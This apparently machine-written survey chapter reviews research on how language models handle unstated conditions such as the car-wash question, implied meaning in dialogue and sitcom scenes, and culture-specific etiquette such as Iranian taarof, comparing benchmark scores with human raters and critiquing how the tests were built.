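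Two numbers describe a model's behaviour on the pairs. *p*_A is how often it chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the unstated condition applies. *p*_R is how often it chooses the same action when the edit has removed the condition. *Selectivity* is the difference between them:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy on the two versions:

½[*p*_A + (1 − *p*_R)] = (1 + *S*)/2

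A model that always answers "drive" has *p*_A = 1 and *p*_R = 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss, but it would get full marks on a test that used only the first version of each pair.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the condition applied and 18 per cent of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. It ranked first of the ten models on the usual measure, *p*_A, but fourth on the paired measure.

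| | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over people is far too small to mean anything. The human score is also inflated, because the same ratings decided which pairs went into the test. GPT-5.4 did clearly worse than the raters. It did fairly well on questions where the condition applied, but it chose the cautious action in nearly a third of the cases that didn't call for it.

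These measures treat the two kinds of error as equally bad, but one is usually worse. Someone who drives to collect a lamp still gets the lamp home, while someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. Selectivity is the better guide to whether a model has taken the condition into account, but *p*_A may matter more to a user who only wants advice that works.

The car wash type of condition, which depends on an object's presence, was again the hardest. Models chose correctly on its 16 pairs 73 per cent of the time when the condition applied, compared with at least 92 per cent in every other family. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average. Human raters had agreed on the answers to all these questions, so unclear questions can't explain the errors.

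Li and colleagues' conclusion that "frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem" is too sweeping. GPT-5.4 was right on 47 per cent of the presence questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96 per cent.

### Prompts that seem to help

The pairs are also a stricter test of remedies like Jo's. The answer to Jo's only question was "drive", so a prompt that made the model favour driving in every case would have looked as good as one that made it take the car into account.

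Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious object or place in the question was missing. This hardly changed DeepSeek R1's answers when the condition applied, but the model became far more likely to act on conditions that weren't there, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

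With the instruction to list conditions, the share of the earlier set of 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent. But on the prompts where an unstated condition applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent.

Li and colleagues didn't test Jo's framework, so none of this shows that it fails. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that it was fragile. With the framework as its only instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 attempts, and mentioned every time that the car had to be there. When the framework was part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products, the model recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

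### Having the knowledge and applying it

The STAR framework contains no facts about cars or car washes, so a model that fails without it and succeeds with it must already have had the information about what a car wash requires. The framework makes the model state the task before choosing an action, much as Soru's derivation from axioms starts with the goal of washing the car.

Some wrong answers mention that the car has to be at the car wash. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense only "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and then chose "walk". In the follow-up study, seven of the 20 answers with the second long prompt mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

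*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* investigates this gap with SaliTrap, a test from July 2026 with 1,145 items. Each item asks for help with something impossible and surrounds it with about six irrelevant numbers, such as prices and times, that invite calculation. There are four kinds of trap:

- A tool lacks a property it needs, as when someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon.
- The surroundings stop something from working, as when someone wants to light a lighter 50 metres under water.
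- The plan gets time or biology wrong, as when someone buys umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- A substitute breaks a rule, as when someone offers a photograph of banknotes as payment.

A model avoided the trap only if it pointed out the problem and refused to supply a plan that ignored it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8 per cent of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5 per cent, and eight models avoided less than 30 per cent. Average scores were lower on items with more irrelevant figures.

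These percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers tried candidate items on four strong models, had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the ones that were too easy, and kept versions that caused failures. They then ran the same four models on the finished test. The low scores are therefore partly a result of how the items were selected, as the paper acknowledges when it describes SaliTrap as a way to expose weaknesses.

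The responses are more informative than the scores because they show that many models noticed the problem and helped anyway. GLM-5.1 avoided 27.1 per cent of the traps. In another 44.0 per cent of cases, it pointed out the problem early on and then supplied the plan. The paper reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising a trap, but this figure excludes cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including them brings the figure below two thirds.

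The researchers returned to such cases and asked four models about the impossible step alone, without the errand and the numbers. The models now answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that they had the knowledge, but only for cases where they had already shown some awareness of the problem. On items where a model never raised an objection, it could still have lacked the knowledge.

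Telling models to check whether a task was feasible raised their scores considerably. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. Without matching tasks that are possible, nobody can tell whether the instruction made the models better at recognizing impossible tasks or just more likely to object to any task.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from a model's internal activity whether an unstated condition applied to the prompt. The probe was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. But its readings correlated only weakly with how strongly each model favoured the right answer (0.13 and 0.22, respectively).

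They then recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt that stated the condition and copied it into the model while it processed the version without the condition. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the answer strongly in the right direction. It had little effect on prompts where the condition didn't apply, so the copied activity wasn't simply making the model more cautious. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure had almost no effect.

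Two models are too few to support the claim in that paper's title. The prompts came from the earlier set of 500, whose paired versions differed by about ten words on average, so the probe may have learned to recognise differences in wording instead of the condition itself. That would also explain why its readings were so weakly related to the answers. Repeating the experiment on the 100 minimal pairs would help settle this.

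Li, Krishnan and Padman also reported that the same four prompting methods as in the minimal-pair study made models much more likely to apply conditions that were absent. Most of this effect disappeared with the minimal pairs. The grading may explain the difference, because Li, Krishnan and Padman had a language model judge the answers. In a separate check, Li and colleagues found that a judge given the unstated condition marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the condition no longer applied.

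A model may not act on a condition even when the prompt states it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 500 everyday choices in which the prompt included both the deciding fact and a misleading association. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6 per cent of cases, GPT in 8.8, Claude in 16.2 and DeepSeek in 36.4. The prompts contained the information needed, so the errors must have come from how the models used it.

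Together these experiments are strong evidence that models often fail because they don't apply what they know, though no single experiment proves it. If so, writing down more facts about car washes would do little good. The models would need a better way of picking out the fact that matters, which is the problem Bar-Hillel raised against McCarthy's plan for getting to the airport.

### Later models

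The car wash question has become nearly useless for testing new models. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said the example no longer works because "it's been learned". Opper put the question to models again, and in answers stored in June 2026 they voted to take the car. One supported its choice by mentioning which models had passed the test.

The minimal-pair study covers models available in July 2026, and the newest models in the SaliTrap study came out in April. SimpleBench, a related test, has results for later models. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording, many of which depend on noticing something obvious that the question doesn't point out. According to SimpleBench's page, people averaged 83.7 per cent, and the best model in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4. The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported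 that Claude Fable had set a record of 81.9 by June 2026.

Models from September 2026 have passed the human average on SimpleBench. The website Tabbit lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5. The human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, so the models' three-point lead is weak evidence that they are better. The gain of ten points in less than a year is more impressive, but because SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions, a model that had merely learned to expect a trick would do well on it.

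## How well models recover implied meaning

To answer the car wash question, a model has to notice a fact about the situation that the asker left out. With an implicature, it has to work out what the speaker is implying. For example, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks, "Are you going out?" She wants him to take the bag with him, so if he answers with his plans for the evening, he has misunderstood her.

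### Two early studies

Nate's story comes from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, in which Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) compared seven models with 374 people. The multiple-choice questions covered seven phenomena: indirect requests, irony, metaphor, deceit, jokes, replies that break one of Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences make a coherent story.

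Most of the wrong options represented a particular kind of mistake. In the question about Nate's wife, the literal option was that she wanted to know his plans. Another option, that she wanted him to bring his friends over, was related only to the topic of going out. The smallest models did no better than chance. The best, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some of the tasks. When they were wrong, they mostly chose the literal option, which fits the words but misses the implied meaning, as people did. Models did worst on jokes, irony and broken maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline 55 per cent of the time.

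Hu and colleagues then removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, in both people and models, and much less for indirect requests. This makes sense, because "It is so pleasant here" is ironic only if the children are fighting in the back of the car, whereas "I am getting cold" is a familiar way of asking for something. When the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. They apparently relied more on which words were present than on who did what to whom.

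In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) investigated what kind of training produces the ability to recover implied meaning. They used 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no, such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves." For most models, they wrote two versions of each exchange, one ending "which means yes" and the other "which means no", and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people averaged 86.

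Models' accuracy varied greatly with the form of instruction tuning their developers had used. Some developers write one instruction for a whole collection of examples, such as "Say whether this review is positive," while others write a separate instruction for each example. The table shows each group's accuracy after the models had seen five solved examples.

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
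| Pretraining only | 53–69 |
| Further training on dialogue | 53 |
| Instruction tuning, one instruction per collection | 47–62 |
| Instruction tuning, one instruction per example | 74–82 |

The companies behind the best group kept most details of their training secret, so other differences may have contributed. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of a Cohere model: the one without this kind of tuning scored 65 per cent, and the one with it scored 75 per cent. Training on conversations did not help the one dialogue model in the study, although conversations are full of indirect replies. That model was small, so its result is weak evidence about dialogue in general.

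GPT-4 reached 86.5 per cent, level with the average person, when the solved examples also showed step-by-step reasoning. But its lead over Cohere's model came mostly from replies that mean the same thing in almost any situation, such as "Some" in answer to "You know all these people?" The two models did about equally well on replies whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "I've gotta get up early" in answer to the offer of a nightcap.

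### Sitcom scenes in English and Mandarin

A much larger comparison appeared in November 2026. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) built *PILAPS*, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. They added indirect yes-or-no replies to the seven phenomena that Hu and colleagues had tested, which makes eight. In each language there are three kinds of material:

- 165 short scenes that researchers wrote for testing, covering the original seven phenomena
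- 718 questions with indirect replies, from the same collection that Ruis and colleagues used
- 60 longer scenes from a television comedy, with 20 each for humour, irony and broken maxims

The English comedy is *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese one is *My Own Swordsman*. For the other material, language models generated Chinese versions of the English items, and people checked and revised them. They replaced names and idioms instead of translating them word for word, and dropped five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese.

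In one of the English scenes, Mark tells Tom that he is ready to go home. Tom says he has only just arrived, and Mark answers, "Good, perfect timing." Mark means that Tom can now drive him home. The literal option is that Mark is pleased by the coincidence.

Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, answered the comedy questions. So did eight models, with any built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The scores are percentages, and random guessing would score 20 for humour and 25 for the others.

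| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Mandarin humour | Mandarin irony | Mandarin maxims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 66.5 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 85 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |
| Average of all eight models | 42 | 54 | 53 | 42 | 52 | 49 |

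Most of the models scored well below the native speakers. Gemini 3.5 Flash outscored the native speakers on everything except Mandarin maxims, where the one-point difference is not meaningful because each scene is worth five points. DeepSeek V4 Flash also outscored the native speakers on Mandarin humour and matched them on English irony.

The humour scores are hard to interpret, partly because the only answer counted as correct is the scriptwriters' punchline. In one scene, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, Daniel tells him to look on the bright side, and Jake asks what the bright side is. The correct answer is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." Somebody who prefers "At least you two never moved in together" gets no credit, which may be part of the reason people scored only 66 per cent. A model could also have remembered the punchline, because the scripts are on the web and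 the researchers kept the dialogue, though they changed the characters' names and shortened the set-ups. Memory is a less likely explanation for Gemini's 95 per cent on irony, because the researchers wrote those answer options.

All eight models did worse on the comedy scenes than on the written ones. Over the three phenomena that both kinds of material cover, their average score fell from 65 to 50 per cent in English and from 61 to 48 in Mandarin. Cao and colleagues suggest that longer dialogue forces a model to combine clues from several turns. The native speakers didn't take the written questions, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from the comedy scenes being harder for everyone. People still averaged 77 per cent on the English comedy scenes and 82.5 on the Mandarin ones.

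### Remarks taken at face value

Models also made different mistakes from people. Of the wrong answers to the comedy questions, these percentages were literal readings:

| | Models | Native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English humour | 38 | 21 |
| English irony | 54 | 45 |
| English maxims | 65 | 60 |
| Mandarin humour | 30 | 12 |
| Mandarin irony | 76 | 15 |
| Mandarin maxims | 36 | 17 |

The native speakers made only about 20 mistakes on each of Mandarin irony and maxims, so their percentages there are rough. The difference is clearer as a share of all answers, right and wrong. In English, models took ironic remarks literally about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent for people. In Mandarin, the figures were about 36 and 1.5 per cent.

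Cao and colleagues attribute this to the literal option usually resembling the remark. When Mark says "perfect timing", the literal option is also about timing, whereas the correct one is about a lift home and has almost nothing in common with his words. A model that isn't sure what Mark means may favour the option closest to his words. The researchers did not test this explanation, though they could easily do so by rewriting the literal options in words that don't echo the remark.

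Better models make fewer literal errors mainly because they make fewer errors overall. On the written English scenes, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave only six wrong answers that the researchers could classify, and all six were literal.

### Thinking about the speaker and thinking step by step

If models stop at the literal meaning, telling them to think further might help. Cao and colleagues tried this in two ways. They had the model either reason step by step about the scene or describe what the speaker was thinking, feeling or trying to do. The model then saw the question again, along with its own notes, and chose an answer.

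The two instructions had opposite effects on the share of errors that were literal (in per cent):

| | No extra instruction | Step by step | Speaker's mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written scenes, English | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Written scenes, Mandarin | 66 | 67 | 60 |
| Comedy scenes, English | 52 | 55 | 51 |
| Comedy scenes, Mandarin | 47 | 51 | 46 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy most on the indirect yes-or-no replies, by 5.7 percentage points in English and 3.4 in Mandarin. Thinking about the speaker raised it most on the comedy scenes, by 3.3 points in English and 5.9 in Mandarin. However, this gain was not reliably larger than the gains on other material.

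A plausible reason is that the two kinds of material leave different things unstated. To understand that "I have to work" means "no", a model needs a short chain of inference about Friday evenings and parties. In a comedy scene, it needs to know what a character wants, and the clues may be several lines earlier. Going through the scene step by step keeps the model's attention on the words, which probably makes the literal reading seem better supported. A question about what the speaker is thinking directs its attention to the difference between what the speaker says and what the speaker means.

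The second result may have a less flattering explanation. The most successful version of that instruction told the model to look "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". In the scenes with a literal option, that option is always wrong, so the instruction hints at which answer to rule out. Scenes in which speakers mean exactly what they say would show whether the instruction improves a model's judgement or only makes it avoid literal readings. On the written scenes, many of the remaining errors moved from the literal option to other wrong options, so the models sometimes avoided the literal reading without finding what the speaker meant. PragReST's training likewise reduced literal readings but not unsupported conclusions.

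The gains also varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B improved with both instructions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had little room to improve, got slightly worse with both.

### Where the models come from

Averaged over all the tasks, the four models from Chinese developers and the four from American developers scored about the same in English, at 67 and 66 per cent. In Mandarin, the Chinese developers' models scored 71 per cent and the American developers' models 56, a difference that a test in English alone would have missed.

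The most obvious cause is the training text. Only about 8 per cent of the training mixture for Meta's Llama 3 models was multilingual, whereas DeepSeek has reported heavily emphasising Chinese. But three of the four American models in the study are Llamas, and the fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 93 per cent in both languages. The Llamas' average fell from 57 per cent in English to 44 per cent in Chinese. Cao and colleagues showed that the pattern holds when any one model is removed, but not that it holds without all the Llamas. They describe the link to a model's origin only as an association, and even that may be too general. The safer conclusion is that models trained on little Chinese are bad at recovering implied meaning in Chinese.

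The difference may come partly from knowledge of the language and partly from knowledge of local custom, which can change what a polite refusal means. The study doesn't separate the two.

### One question in several scenes

Irony in a test is often recognisable from the remark alone. DRInQ, which Arai and Ren released in May 2026, makes it much harder to rely on wording alone, because the same question appears in several scenes and means something different in each. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to his daughter while she is playing a video game. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, it implies that she hasn't done hers.

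The researchers picked 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. They gave GPT-4o a list of 23 things a speaker might do with a question, such as warn, invite, insult or apologise. For each combination of a question and one of these acts, GPT-4o wrote a scene and the comment that the question would convey there. It could decline combinations that made no sense. For example, it is hard to think of a scene in which "Have you done your homework?" would be a promise.

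Each DRInQ test item has five options. One is the intended comment, one is what the question would mean without any scene, and three are comments that fit the same question in other scenes. All five are reasonable readings of the words, so a model that ignores the scene has little basis for choosing among them. DRInQ resembles the minimal pairs about couches and lamps in this respect.

Five people judged each item, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. The answer that these people chose became the correct one, even if GPT-4o had intended another. This left 819 items. From these, Arai and Ren picked 400 hard ones, on which models had tended to disagree with people or people had disagreed with GPT-4o's intended answer. Accuracy on the hard items was as follows:

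| | Accuracy (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| People | 88 |
| OpenAI o3 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 |

The way the researchers chose the items exaggerates this gap. They picked some items because models got them wrong, which lowers the models' scores. The human average is also inflated if it comes from the same people whose agreement decided which items to keep, since it could then hardly have been below 80 per cent. GPT-4o's best score on all 819 items was 82 per cent.

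The hard items are also unusual in that GPT-4o's intended answer matched the human consensus on only 27 per cent of them, compared with 94 per cent of the rest. The human consensus is the right standard if the aim is to understand people, but some of the models' mistakes may be correct guesses about the meaning GPT-4o intended to convey.

Arai and Ren describe the opposite of the literal mistakes, with models inferring a hidden meaning where people did not. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn the volume down. People took this as a plain request, but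 a model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

Models read too much into the word "confidently" and the sheepish expression, while people imagined two siblings with shopping bags. This is possibly because every detail in a short written scene tends to serve a purpose, so a reader who treats the scene as a puzzle will look for a use for each one.

Models read too little into the comedy scenes and too much into these, so it is too simple to call them literal-minded. In both cases they seem to lack a sense of how much the situation supports. Instructions to be charitable, or to ignore details that don't matter, helped the smaller models. With instructions to work through the question, the scene and the speaker's intention in order, GPT-5 nano improved the most, from 41 to 73 per cent on the whole set. The larger models hardly changed.

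### What a choice of answers can show

Multiple-choice tests make implied meaning easier to identify than it is in conversation, because thinking of the right interpretation is often harder than recognising it. When a timid guest asks "Don't you feel cold?", the host has to work out the meaning without a list of five options.

Models can also choose the right answer from the options alone, without the speaker's remark. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition and Cancellation*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) had models say whether an implied statement was true or false. In one item, a speaker says "Some places nail them for tax," which implies that not all places do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every item of this kind right even when the researchers removed the remark and its context. A statement that not all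 places do something is usually true, so a perfect score on these items is no evidence that a model understood the speaker.

Models did less well on other material. The newest one in the study, GPT-5.4, got 81 per cent of the implicatures in invented conversations right when it could reason first, compared with 91 per cent for people. In real telephone conversations, people scored 78 per cent and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60, while the other leading models scored below 50.

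The telephone result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the two scores measure different things. Models had to prefer "true" to "false", while people rated how likely the statement was on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted an implicature as recognised if the rating was above the raters' usual level. Half of the items used to set that level contained a further remark that cancelled the implicature, which lowered the level. A person could therefore get credit while still thinking the statement rather doubtful. For example, "We're close to the golf course" is supposed to convey that the speakers play golf near their home, but a listener might well want more evidence before believing that.

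Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models revise their interpretation when a speaker cancels an implicature. For example, someone who says that Cai was looking for help with the drinks may add that Cai must have dealt with it by now. On the telephone items, the best model both drew the original conclusion and became less confident of it in 40 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for people. The same difference in scoring affects the first part of the task, drawing the original conclusion. The gap was much smaller on the second part alone, becoming less confident, where the best model scored 84 per cent and people scored 92.

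Arai and Ren accept that choosing an answer is only a stand-in for conversation. They defend it as a minimum test because scoring is easy and consistent, and a wrong choice shows which misreading the model selected. This allowed Cao and colleagues to measure literal errors. With free replies, someone would first have to decide how the model had interpreted the speaker in each one.

A model that passes such a test may still reply badly. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2024) compared models' replies to non-literal remarks with two kinds of reply, one suited to the speaker's real intention and the other to a literal misreading. In Nate's case, "I'll take it with me" would suit the real intention and "Yes, to the cinema" the literal misreading. On average, models were worse at giving a suitable reply than at picking out the right meaning.

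Failing a test of judgement doesn't prove that a model would reply badly, either. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models both as speakers and as judges of other replies. When choosing between wordings such as "the sun" and "a sun", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word themselves, but they were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate when judging whether a finished sentence was appropriate. The small model Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern on one set of questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?", to which a good reply is that there isn't one. It challenged the false assumption in only 2 per cent of its own replies, but judged other replies correctly more than 30 per cent of the time. The study did not test implicature, where the results might differ.

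Free-form answers would avoid some of these problems, but they have to be graded. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) had models explain in their own words what a speaker intended, and GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of ten against a reference answer. If GPT-4.1 over-interprets sheepish expressions, it may give high scores to other models that make the same mistake. The survey *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* found that automatic scoring against labelled answers dominates the field, and recommended adding human judges for qualities such as politeness.

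None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash had already outscored the native speakers on most of the comedy questions with minimal reasoning, so newer models would probably score near the maximum on that test. They might still do badly at DRInQ's harder task of judging how much can be inferred from a scene, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored only five points higher than GPT-4o.

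## Whose social conventions models follow

A taxi driver in Iran may say at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A passenger who thanks the driver and walks off has made a mistake, because the driver expects the fare and the polite reply is to insist on paying. Iranians call this ritual courtesy *taarof*. It also includes turning down things one would like, offering things one doesn't expect anyone to take, and deflecting compliments while the other person repeats them.

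A driver who really wanted to give the ride away could use the same words, so the passenger has to know the custom.

### A test of taarof

In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness. They assembled 450 short scenes set in Iran, each with a place, two roles and an opening remark, and had models reply in their own words. They based the appropriate behaviour for each scene on academic and cultural guides to Iranian manners, and five native speakers reviewed it. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply matched that behaviour, and it agreed with human judgements on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 replies.

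About 70 per cent of the scenes call for taarof. In one, a boss gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. In the other scenes, taarof would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful. A model that had learned only that Iranians refuse offers would wrongly decline the tea.

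The researchers also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. "Heritage speakers" are people with a family background in Persian. The figures are percentages of appropriate replies:

| | Scenes that call for taarof | Other scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

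The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did about as well as people who had not grown up with the Iranian custom. The models were seldom rude. A program that rates politeness classed 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7 per cent were appropriate by Iranian standards. Most of the inappropriate replies were courteous in a different way. For example, a model might accept an offer with warm thanks.

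The models had learned more about taarof than these scores suggest. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and the other four models improved too. The English scenes already said that they took place in Iran, but deleting this hardly changed the larger models' scores. The models evidently followed the social conventions associated with the language of the conversation and gave little weight to the country. This is a serious fault in an assistant for travellers, who mostly ask about Iran in their own language.

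Models sometimes gave bad reasons for appropriate replies. GPT-4o did better when the other person was a woman (43.6 per cent against 30.9), and in one scene it insisted on paying for dinner because it was "customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". Taarof calls for insisting regardless of gender, and nobody had told the model it was a man. Some of the non-Iranian participants gave the same reason.

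### Learning taarof from examples

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach the custom to Llama 3 8B, a small model. On new scenes that called for taarof, it first scored 37.2 per cent. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6. Further training on good replies raised it to 59.0, and preference tuning on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5. The training set had only 532 items.

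On the 27 test scenes where taarof was out of place, the tuned model gave 19 appropriate replies, up from 17, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

Iranians pick up taarof over years of offering and refusing, but the model came close to the native speakers' score after training on a few hundred written examples. This counts against the view that only people who take part in a custom can learn it. The comparison calls for caution, though, because GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also graded the test, and the native speakers answered a different selection of scenes. Each scene also ended after one reply, so the test couldn't measure whether the model can tell if a third "no" is still a courtesy, which is often the hard part of real taarof.

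### Rules of thumb

Before models could pick up customs from a handful of examples, researchers tried to collect social norms in bulk, much as they had collected everyday events for ATOMIC. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave paid workers 104,000 one-sentence situations, many of them from advice columns and from internet forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. The workers wrote down the norms that each situation brought to mind, as if explaining them to a five-year-old. They produced 292,000 *rules of thumb*, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

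One situation can produce several conflicting rules. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the collection includes the rules that injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is all right. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule and how much social pressure was behind it. This records a norm better than a verdict alone, because it keeps the disagreement. The collection covers only the English-speaking cultures of North America, as Forbes and colleagues acknowledge.

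### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained on 1.7 million judgements, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry. Anyone could type an action into a website and get Delphi's judgement of it. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labelled throwing a ball okay but throwing a meatball rude. On judgements held back from training, Delphi gave the workers' answer 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3.

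The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and soon found its weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi thought it wasteful to spend 15 billion dollars on Christmas presents for one's children, but okay to spend 15 million. Visitors also got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal pronouncements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* adds that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers noted that it had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

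Few people anywhere think that 15 million dollars is a normal amount to spend on Christmas presents, so Delphi's verdict was a mistake. More data of the same kind might have fixed it, but Delphi could not have learned from that data what people outside the workers' own society think.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) made a related criticism. Delphi's developers had described it as a model of *descriptive* ethics, which reports what people think is right without endorsing it. The paper questioned how diverse the judgements were, and argued that even a representative collection would not help, because a machine that gives moral judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend. This argument is persuasive about the website, since somebody who types in a question and reads "It's wrong" has received a moral verdict. The objection would be much weaker if the answer read, "Most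 of the Americans we asked would call this wrong."

The developers later came closer to that wording. In a 2022 revision of their first paper, they wrote that Delphi predicted "the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), they described the same figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions matched the workers' labels. They also described those workers as mostly educated, white and American, and acknowledged that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

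It still defends learning from many people's judgements, arguing that researchers who write the principles themselves put more of their own values into the system. To deal with shared prejudice, it borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea that ethics must "work from both ends". Judgements about cases shape the principles, and principles of justice can overrule popular judgements. This is a sensible remedy for racism but of little use for manners, because no principle of justice determines whether an employee should accept the first offer of coffee.

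### Etiquette in 75 countries

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could adjust their judgments of manners to suit the country. The model classifies behavior in about 2,600 short stories, covering 75 countries, as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one story, Michael finishes his plate to show how much he enjoyed dinner. In Egypt this is a mistake, because leaving a little food signals abundance.

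The model gets either the rule itself, a general value plus the name of the country, or the country alone. The best models of the time got 51 to 56 per cent right with only the country. Even when given the rule, most did clearly worse than people, who got 95.6 per cent right. The stronger models also did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic ones.

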